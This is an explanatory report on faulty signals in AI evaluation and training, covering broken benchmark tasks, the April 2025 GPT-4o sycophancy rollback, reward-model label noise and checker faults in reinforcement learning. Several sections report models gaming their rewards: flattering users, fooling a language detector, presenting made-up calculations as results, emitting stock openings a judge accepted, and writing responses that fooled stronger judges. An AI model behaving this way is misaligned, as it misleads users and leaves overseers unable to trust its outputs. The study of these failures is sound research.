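
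OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, but the true share could be higher because the 445 unflagged tasks did not get the same close review.

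Some of these tasks are broken because their tests are too weak. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, those models passed at least 10 broken tasks out of every 100 in the benchmark. They could have passed them through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory, as well as by writing correct code.

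### Reconciling the error rates

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automated grader. They found that the grader had wrongly rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%), far fewer than OpenAI's 59.4% might suggest. The sample was small, and it was not random because the patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even with a random sample of this size, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

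The difference arises mainly because OpenAI examined only problems that a strong model often failed. Its 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark if the 362 it did not examine are sound. If no correct patch can pass on those 82, a weak model that solves 150 of the 418 sound problems will fail 350 in total, and 23% of its failures will be on faulty problems. A strong model that solves 400 of the sound problems will fail only 100, and 82% of its failures will be on faulty ones. As in the review queue, the share of false alarms rises as the model improves.

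The two organizations also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, while METR counted only failing patches that a model had submitted and a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails a faulty test can still be wrong for another reason or too poorly written to merge.

METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Correcting for the 3.7% hardly changed the results, but the assumption would be riskier for a model near the top of the benchmark, because faulty problems could account for most of its failures.

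| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Passing AI patches that maintainers would not merge, adjusted | roughly half |
| Yu and colleagues | Passing AI patches that stronger tests rejected | 19.8% of 11,041 |
| *RoboBugBench*, citing earlier work | Problems for which at least one wrong patch passes | 77% of SWE-bench Verified |
| METR | Issues with a failing patch that maintainers considered valid | 1 of 27 |
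| OpenAI | Often-failed problems with faulty tests or descriptions | at least 59.4% of 138 |
| OpenAI | Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% or 34.1% of 731 |

These figures are not interchangeable. The 77% and the 19.8%, for instance, are compatible because a problem counts towards the first if even one wrong patch passes. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies and benchmarks of this kind and declined to combine their rates for the same reason. They also warn that additional tests can both expose faults and reject valid alternatives. To tell whether a set of tests is too strict or too lenient, a developer therefore needs a sample of both its passes and its failures.

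### Merge decisions in real projects

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions about old issues. In real projects, the person who merges a patch has to live with the result. Merge decisions in real projects look much more favorable to AI. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study of 25,264 pull requests that coding agents made between May and July 2025. Developers merged 81.2% of the requests handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several.

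Those rates don't contradict METR's 37%, because in 78.9% of the cases a single developer read the agent's code, made any necessary repairs and merged the result. That developer may also have requested the work and rejected earlier attempts before opening a pull request. The data end at the merge, so they don't show how often someone later had to reverse or repair the change.

Human reviewers may also rely on the automated checks. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that developers merged 61.4% of 387 agent pull requests affecting build files, which control how software is assembled. They merged most of these unchanged, immediately after the checks passed. If reviewers approve a patch because it passed the checks, their approval is not independent evidence that the checks were right.

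People also accept code that automated tools flag. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of the agents' refactoring pull requests, including many that introduced new Pylint warnings. Warnings that a reviewer read and dismissed were probably false alarms, but the merge record doesn't show which ones reviewers read, and the unread ones might have been correct.

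Rejections are also hard to interpret. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that maintainers closed most of these requests without comment. Some said only that the code looked AI-generated, or refused AI contributions on principle. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that, among AI pull requests that nobody discussed, the accepted and rejected ones had similar effects on code complexity, other quality problems and vulnerabilities. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical analysis of 40,214 pull requests by people and agents, and found that the submitter's attributes had the most influence on whether developers merged a request.

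Reviewers may hold AI-written code to a different standard even when it has passed the same checks as human code. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written code without further explanation than equivalent human code. The question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation, so the survey probably exaggerates the effect of authorship. METR used blinding to try to remove that effect, which is an advantage of its artificial setting.

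The base rate of bad code in real projects is also uncertain. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about a quarter of incoming changes were "low quality or AI-generated". That estimate includes good code written with AI, so it can't be used as that rate. Quality can also change quickly. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described the project as overwhelmed by worthless AI-written security reports. By April 2026 he said that these had stopped and that the project was receiving many good reports, almost all written with AI help.

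### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, after it had passed the company's tests. In use, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing it on April 28. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account of the episode.

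OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of several reward signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

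A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

$$r_{\text{honest}} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad r_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The honest response scores higher when $w$ is below one third. Above that, training favors the flattering response, although neither signal's score for either response has changed.

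Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release specifically measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy as the problem.

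OpenAI had favorable measurements, but a few testers were uneasy about the model. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong. Over the next two days it monitored feedback and early use, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

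People had supplied much of the misleading evidence. The users in the A/B test and those who clicked thumbs-up were human reviewers too, but they were judging whether they liked the responses. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, the company says that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy being told that a risky plan is brilliant and regret it a month later. A human vote is only a utility review if the voter can judge whether the output served its purpose. (LLM judges might not have helped either, since they chose flattering rewrites more often than people did in the experiment described earlier.)

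The withdrawal is good evidence that OpenAI's release process missed a serious fault, because the company reversed a public launch and criticized its own decision. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since OpenAI said only that each change may have contributed, and neither account includes results from the A/B test or from a version trained without the thumbs signal. We also can't calculate a miss rate from one failed release, because updates with less obvious faults may never lead to a public explanation.

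OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgments, even when A/B tests look good. This stricter process will probably also block some good updates. Those mistakes will be hard to count because users will never try the blocked versions.

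## Training experiments with wrong labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of one faulty signal by corrupting labels on purpose and training the same model on the original and the corrupted data. A real-world case such as the GPT-4o update doesn't let them separate that effect from others.

### Swapped preferences

In another experiment from *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu randomly swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models on the results. For a DeBERTa model, swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on untouched test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, swapping 20% lowered it by 2.5 points, and swapping 30% by 4.5. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

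The average reward margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, shrank much faster. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16% of labels are wrong, and that the margin of Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, halves at 33%.

Accuracy and margin behave differently because random swaps make preferences look weaker without reversing them. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the labels is swapped, A appears as the winner with probability

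$$p' = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2s)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and $s$ is 0.2. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, so a reward model with enough data will still rank A first. But the fitted Bradley–Terry score difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A perfectly fitted model's margin would halve by the time 25% of labels were wrong under the same formula. Gemma's 33% must therefore have another cause, perhaps incomplete training or the curve that Wu fitted to only five swap rates.

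A smaller margin does not necessarily harm later training. Developers usually penalize a language model for moving far from its starting point, and *Reward Bias Substitution* points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the strength of this penalty by that constant. A weaker penalty can therefore compensate for shrunken scores, but not for reversed rankings. Wu's reward models ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the clean ones when 10% of labels were swapped, and about 20% when 30% were swapped. Some of these differences would probably also appear between two clean models trained from different random seeds.

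When half of the labels were wrong, the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length. That leaves most of the order unexplained, although Wu concludes that a reward model trained on noise orders responses by length. The ordinary correlation was only 0.15, almost the same as with clean labels (0.16). It rose to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were swapped, so partly corrupted labels seem to make a reward model rely more on length.

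Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is surprising, since a wrong label should matter least when the two responses are about equally good. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns. If annotators also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, experiments with random swaps will understate the damage.

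Wu then had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 responses to 200 prompts, and scored the choices with a clean reward model. The choices of the model trained on 50% swapped labels scored no better than random ones, yet the model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. A developer who watched only the model's own scores would have thought its choices were improving. But the clean reward model is a weak standard of quality, because it matches human judgments on only about two thirds of the test pairs.

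### A few hundred consistent pairs

Much smaller amounts of bad data can have a large effect if the errors all favor the same feature. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added pairs of nearly identical responses, with the formatted version always marked as preferred, and trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often these models picked the formatted version in 200 new pairs of the same kind. An unbiased model would pick it half the time.

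| Training data | Picked bold text | Picked lists |
|---|---|---|
| No formatted responses | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| With 0.14% biased pairs | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| With 0.35% biased pairs | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| With 0.70% biased pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| Original data, formatted responses included | 89.0% | 92.5% |

The 0.70% amounts to at most 500 pairs, whereas Wu swapped about 16,000 pairs and accuracy fell by less than a point. Wu's swaps favored no particular feature, but the responses in each biased pair differed only in format, so a reward model could fit the labels only by rewarding the format. No other training pairs contradicted this pattern, because Zhang and colleagues had removed all the ordinary pairs in which a formatted response lost.

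Ordinary preference data produced an even stronger bias, as the last row of the table shows, so sabotage isn't the only risk. Some of that bias may exist because readers really do like lists, which the experiment didn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models. Offline DPO, which labels one batch of responses before training starts, increased the use of bold text and lists. Methods that keep scoring the model's new responses during training increased it further. After one round with 20,000 prompts, online DPO led to about as much formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000, and later rounds added more.

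Deleting the formatted responses removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy in all four RewardBench categories, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. A better remedy was to train a reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, and penalize any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy.

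### How errors weaken the training signal

When a checker supplies the rewards, its two error rates have a simple joint effect, provided that the errors are random. Let $M$ be the miss rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. A wrong response earns a reward of 1 with probability $M$, and a correct one with probability $1-F$. If $r^*$ is the true verdict (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the expected reward is

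$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = M + (1 - M - F)\,r^*$$

If a share $p$ of a group's responses is correct, the average reward that GRPO subtracts is $M + (1-M-F)p$ in expectation, which leaves

$$\text{correct: } J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } -Jp, \qquad \text{with } J = 1 - M - F$$

A perfect checker would give $1-p$ and $-p$, so random errors multiply the training signal by $J$, the same Youden's J used in the Rogan–Gladen correction. With 20% misses and 10% false alarms, $J$ is 0.7. If a checker reverses 40% of its verdicts, $J$ is 0.2, so training should move in the right direction at about a fifth of the speed. At 50%, $J$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts. Above 50%, $J$ is negative and training makes the model worse. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.

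Whether the model eventually catches up depends on the penalty for moving away from its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best trade-off multiplies the initial odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\beta}$. If the model starts at 20% correct and $\beta$ is 0.25, a perfect checker would raise accuracy to 93%, while one with a $J$ of 0.2 would raise it only to 36%, however long training lasts. The developer would have to reduce the penalty to close the gap.

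Since $J$ only scales the signal, a developer who knows the error rates can correct for random errors by scaling the signal back up. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction, by Cai and colleagues, produced gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers, and that another, by El Mansouri and colleagues, produced gains of up to 6.7 points with reward models.

### Experiments with random errors

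Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for a random selection of mathematics questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. At 50% it failed to learn, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at only 30%, although a $J$ of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning.

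*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reached a similarly favorable conclusion for programming problems. When all the verdicts were reversed for up to 15% of prompts, the best validation score stayed within 2 points of the run without reversals. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score more, by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The difference may come from prompts that the model always fails. If the checker rejects all eight responses, the rewards are equal and the prompt has no effect on training. Reversing all eight verdicts leaves the rewards equal, but reversing only one gives that wrong response a GRPO advantage of +2.65. Wrong labels can therefore harm training by different amounts in two experiments with the same $J$.

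Plesner and colleagues also trained a model on 250 graduate-level science questions and tested it on 198 others. The best validation score was 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% noise, compared with 0.540 before training. The gain from training amounts to only about 12 questions, so this result is weak evidence about whether noise matters.

Random errors did more harm in other setups. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, they lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi attribute these losses partly to a fixed amount of training, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the lack of a common limit on the size of updates.

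### Delay, plateau or collapse

Real checkers make systematic errors, which a model can learn to avoid or trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how such errors affect training on sums of decimal numbers, where the correct answer is always known. They added specific faults to a perfect checker and used it to train two small models. The table shows the models' accuracy on 500 new questions.

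| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a word that fits normal working | 64.3% | 54.3% |
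| Accepts any answer with a word tied to a worse method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false alarms mostly delayed training, because the models stopped using the rejected format and then learned normally. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English did not prevent learning. Qwen began answering in Chinese, while OLMo found a way to fool the language detector. Models can only avoid false alarms this way if some correct answers still earn a reward, so a model can't learn a subject if the checker rejects every answer in it.

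Training plateaued when the checker tolerated near-correct answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. All the responses to a question then received the same reward, so training could no longer improve the model. The last fault in the table, which rewarded the use of a word, made accuracy collapse. As the model learned to use the word, it also switched to presenting made-up results as if it had calculated them.

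To predict which faults are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$, the average true advantage $A^*$ of the responses $S_t$ that contain it:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

The researchers ran about 60 training runs, each with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular short phrase. $C$ is positive if responses containing the phrase are better than average. Rewarding a phrase with a positive $C$ usually led to a plateau. A phrase with a negative $C$ led to collapse if it was common at the start and did little harm if it was rare. Two phrases had nearly the same negative $C$. One appeared in 5.9% of initial responses, and training ended at 89% correct. The other appeared in 12.8%, and training ended at 2% correct.

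A developer could easily overlook such a small difference when testing a checker. The initial miss rate can also be misleading. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the checker's tolerance to accept near-correct answers on only one side of the true value, the checker made fewer misses at the start, but the trained models did worse. They suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

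Faults in the checker did not always harm training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never used the word that caused the worst collapse, so it trained almost as well as with a perfect checker. The same fault also did little damage when the checker accepted the word only half the time, because correct answers were always rewarded and the model earned more reward by solving the problem.

These faults were artificial, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar outcomes with real ones. In one study, more than 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock opening, which an LLM judge accepted even though no answer followed. Other real faults did much less damage. In another study, incomplete software tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. In Xu and colleagues' *TinyV* experiments, correcting the checker when it rejected right answers raised the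 final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### Why misses usually cost more than false alarms

Gupta and Joshi conclude that misses do more harm than false alarms at the same $J$. When errors are random, one reason is that misses add more noise to the rewards on hard prompts. Suppose only 10 of 100 responses to a hard prompt are correct, and two checkers each have a $J$ of 0.3. The first makes no misses but rejects 70% of correct responses, so it accepts three responses, all correct. The second makes no false alarms but accepts 70% of wrong responses, so it accepts 73 responses, only 10 of them correct.

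GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so the extra noise weakens the signal. In large groups, the first checker keeps about 53% of a perfect checker's signal and the second about 20%. In groups of eight, the figures are 33% and 26%, because the first checker often accepts nothing and the group then gives no signal. On easy prompts the order reverses, and false alarms become the more harmful error.

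When errors are random, the measured difference between the effects of false alarms and misses is small and inconsistent. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Rad and colleagues on programming problems, in which training with mostly false alarms ended at 16.0 and training with mostly misses at 14.6, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. In the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, random misses lowered Qwen's score slightly more than random false alarms did, but OLMo lost 13.5 points with false alarms and 6.1 with misses. OLMo reached high accuracy in training, so many of its prompts had become easy, which may explain the reversal.

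Systematic errors make a much larger difference. A false alarm pushes the model away from one kind of correct response, usually towards another, whereas a miss pushes it towards a wrong response. The more often the model repeats that wrong response, the higher the miss rate becomes, so $J$ falls during training and a value measured at the start no longer describes the checker.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

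*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) seems to contradict the favorable results of Lv and Plesner. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model itself had given, instead of reversing rewards at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were replaced.

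Gupta and Joshi attribute the studies' conflicting results to the type of error. When Lv and colleagues reversed a question's rewards, every wrong answer earned a reward, and these mistakes had little in common for the model to learn. A wrong reference answer instead rewards one mistake that the model already tends to make. Corrections based on $J$ also fail on labels from wrong reference answers, even when they use the true error rates.

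The papers' results differ less than their titles do. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 when the labels were reversed for 40% of questions, while Zhu and Kang's lost 9.0 points on the same benchmark with every label wrong. The papers also use different baselines. Lv and colleagues' model reached 72% despite the noise, which looks robust compared with its starting point. Zhu and Kang compared their models with one trained only to use the right answer format, and that model did better than those trained on noisy labels. When they allowed several attempts per problem, the model trained entirely on wrong labels solved fewer problems than it had before training.

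The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used a model's most common wrong answer as the reference. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the labels were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did poorly on new problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models improved little or got worse.

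Researchers disagree about why Qwen models can improve when trained on wrong labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have already seen the MATH-500 benchmark, since it can complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination alone doesn't explain the tolerance for wrong labels, which it attributes to how well a model already fits the task. Under either explanation, a Qwen model that improves despite wrong labels may not have learned much from them.

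This affects most of the evidence, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model and most of them trained it on mathematics. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single run.

### Rubrics and open-ended answers

Developers have long known that optimizing a learned reward too hard can backfire on open-ended tasks. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this "over-optimization" in 2023 and found that a reward model's score eventually diverges from the true reward.

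A newer approach gives an LLM judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and rewards the model for each criterion that the judge marks as met. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), who compared a weak judge's decisions with those of a panel of stronger models. The weak judge had a miss rate of 10.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science rubrics.

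During training with the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were unmet rose from 39% to 65%. The model may have learned to get credit from the judge without meeting the criteria. But the share would also rise if the judge stayed equally accurate while real improvements became rarer, since its errors would then make up more of the new credits. Measuring the share of unmet criteria that the judge credits at each stage of training would help distinguish the two explanations.

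A stronger judge showed no such increase, but when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model apparently met the rubric's criteria but got worse at something the rubric left out. These judges were also automated, so human readers need to confirm the result.

Judges used for evaluation can fail in the same way as those used for training. In another study in the survey, models trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge meant to provide the true score. That judge's high scores were therefore no evidence that the responses had improved.

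### A length penalty with side effects

Removing a known bias from the reward can also make a model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork-V2 reward model and subtracting a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R} = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of tokens and $\lambda$ is 0, 4 or 8. With a $\lambda$ of 4, a response that is 100 tokens shorter gains four points.

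The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these side effects. Without the penalty, both confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at their original levels, so the reward model alone did not cause the change.

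According to the paper, this happened because training pressure moved from length to confidence, another feature that the reward model favors. That explanation fits the results of Fein and colleagues, who found that the same reward model penalized correct answers stated with doubt. The length penalty may also have discouraged expressions of doubt directly, because they add tokens. The shorter responses may also have left less room to work out an answer.

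*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set, because the trained model will write different ones. The paper recommends using the repaired reward to train at least two models, or to select the best of many responses from each, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. None of the 30 repairs it reviews was published with enough evidence to rule out such side effects.

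## Spending a limited budget of human review

Human review can catch labeling errors before they reach users or training, but false alarms use up much of reviewers' limited time. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model trained on about 378,000 clinical notes would generate notes that revealed a patient's sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV or depression. GPT-5 flagged the notes it judged to disclose the diagnosis. One of the researchers then labeled a random sample of 300 generated notes without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. GPT-5 had caught all 32 real disclosures in the sample, but 19 of its 51 flags (37%) were false alarms.

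Most of the false alarms occurred when the judge had cited only symptoms as evidence. It had done so for 18 of the 51 flagged notes, and 15 of those flags were wrong. For the other 33, it had cited the diagnosis itself or a medication, and only four of those flags were wrong. The researchers therefore reviewed all 1,270 positive verdicts in the study that rested on symptoms alone (1,084 on generated notes and 186 on the patient records that served as ground truth) and overturned 1,008 of them (79%).

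The initial sample made this review efficient by showing which flags were mostly wrong, but much of the work was probably avoidable. The judge's prompt told it to count symptoms attributed to the patient as a disclosure, whereas the human annotator asked whether the note described the patient as having the diagnosis. A small pilot could have exposed this mismatch before the judge labeled anything else. If the researchers had discarded every flag based on symptoms alone, they would have lost 262 correct verdicts and saved 1,270 reviews.

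They also found an error that no review of flags could have revealed. The ground-truth labels marked 29 patients as not having the diagnosis, although the judge had cited evidence of it in their records. Failed calls to the judge's API had produced duplicate records, and 24 of the 29 labels were wrong. These errors came from the software around the judge, even though the judge itself had missed nothing in the sample of 300.

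### Sampling what the gate passed

The gate in the earlier example flags 1,400 of 10,000 responses and passes 8,600. Reviewers who read all the flagged responses will find that 450 are bad, but they still won't know whether the gate passed 50 bad responses or 2,000. To estimate that number, they have to read a random sample of the passed responses.

If a share $q$ of the passed responses is bad, a random sample of $n$ will contain no bad ones with probability $(1-q)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

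$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers find no failures in 300 responses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. At five minutes per response, this review takes 25 hours, compared with 117 hours for the queue. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 responses with no failures, or 250 hours of review.

A limit of 1% still allows for 86 bad responses among 8,600. With 450 more in the queue, the miss rate would be 16%. A clean sample is therefore better evidence of the quality of what users receive than of how well the labeler catches bad responses. The sample in the clinical study included 249 notes that the judge had passed, so at most about 1.2% of such notes contained a disclosure. But the sample had only 32 real disclosures, so the judge's miss rate could still be as high as 9%.

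In the gate example, 50 of the 8,600 passed responses are bad, so a sample of 300 would contain 1.7 of them on average and none 17% of the time. If the reviewer found two, the upper limit would rise to about 2.1%. The limits also depend on the reviewer recognizing every bad response. A reviewer who overlooks half of them and finds none in a sample of 300 can only establish that the share is below 2%.

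A developer who suspects that the grader misses more bad responses of a certain kind can sample that kind more heavily. Suppose the developer suspects long responses, which make up 1,720 of the passed responses, and the reviewer reads 200 of those and 100 of the other 6,880. In the estimate of how many bad responses passed, each bad long response in the sample counts as 8.6 and each bad shorter one as 68.8. Without these weights, the estimate would be too high if long responses are bad more often.

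### Choosing which cases go to people

When developers build a preference dataset, they can have people label some pairs and leave the rest to a model. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method for deciding which pairs people should label. The researchers collected MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs with both human and GPT-4 labels. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of label and measured each model's accuracy on RewardBench. They then fitted a regression that predicts this accuracy from characteristics of the pairs given human labels in the mixture, such as prompt length and the similarity of the two responses. The regression let them compare many more mixtures without training a reward model on each, and pick the one with the highest predicted accuracy.

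On MultiPref, a mixture of human and AI labels that used about 37% of the human labels beat the fully human-labeled dataset. Miranda reports similar patterns on other datasets, including HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. Human labels tended to help most on prompts with moderately complex requests or moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for models.

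The 37% does not count the human labels used to learn which pairs to send to people, and that step required labels on every pair in MultiPref. The method therefore saves money only on later datasets, and only if they resemble MultiPref. The result also doesn't prove that GPT-4's labels were closer to what people want. A reward model can match some of RewardBench's labels by recognizing formats, and training on a mixture of human and GPT-4 labels could raise its score because GPT-4 and the benchmark's labels favor the same kinds of responses.

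If a judge writes out its reasoning, a developer can use that text to decide which cases need a person. *Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling*, presented at the ICML 2026 conference, applies this to labels for generated images. Its router monitors the reasoning step by step and can hand the case to a person before the judge finishes. Handing a case over early saves computation but wastes reviewers' time if done too soon. Within a fixed budget of human review, the router gives priority to cases where a separate scoring model predicts that a person would disagree with the judge. Its labels were more accurate than those of the methods it was compared with at the same budget.

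A router might learn to detect, for example, when a judge checks a solution only against the solver's own rule, as many judges did in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. But it can still miss a confident error of a new kind, so developers also need human review of a random sample of the cases it did not escalate.

### Rechecking rejections with another model

A second model can also reread the flagged responses before any person does. Suppose it overturns 80% of the false alarms in the queue of 1,400, but also 10% of the correct flags. The queue shrinks to 595 responses, of which 68% are bad, and reviewers save 67 hours, but misses rise from 50 to 95.

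Cai and colleagues tested such appeals while training models on mathematics. A rule-based checker graded the responses, and TinyV, a small language model, rechecked a random selection of the rejections. During the training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV rechecked 7,963 responses, or 8.1% of the total, and overturned 22.9% of those rejections.

The appeals alone did not reliably help. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 31.6% with only the rules and 30.1% with the appeals added, and only one of the four models in the study did better with appeals. An appeal can only turn a rejection into an acceptance, so any new error TinyV introduces is a wrong answer accepted. These errors may have outweighed the benefit of accepting more correct answers.

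The appeals were more useful for estimating the checker's false-alarm rate. If TinyV rechecks a share $q$ of the rejections and overturns $m$ of them, the total number of false alarms is about $m/q$. Let $a$ be the number of accepted responses, which Cai and colleagues assume are nearly all correct. The estimated false-alarm rate is then

$$\hat F = \frac{m/q}{m/q + a}$$

If the checker accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and TinyV overturns 25 of 100 rejections, about 100 of the 400 rejections are false alarms and $\hat F$ is 100/(600 + 100), or 14%.

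Cai and colleagues then use $\hat F$ to weight the training updates. In this example, an accepted response gets a weight of $\hat F$ = 0.14 and a rejected one gets $\hat F - 1$ = −0.86. The checker accepts 86% of correct responses, so their average weight is 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.14 × 0.86 = 0, and random false alarms no longer discourage them on average. Wrong responses have an average weight of −J (Youden's J), so training still discourages them. With this correction, average accuracy rose to 33.7%, and all four models did better than with the rules alone.

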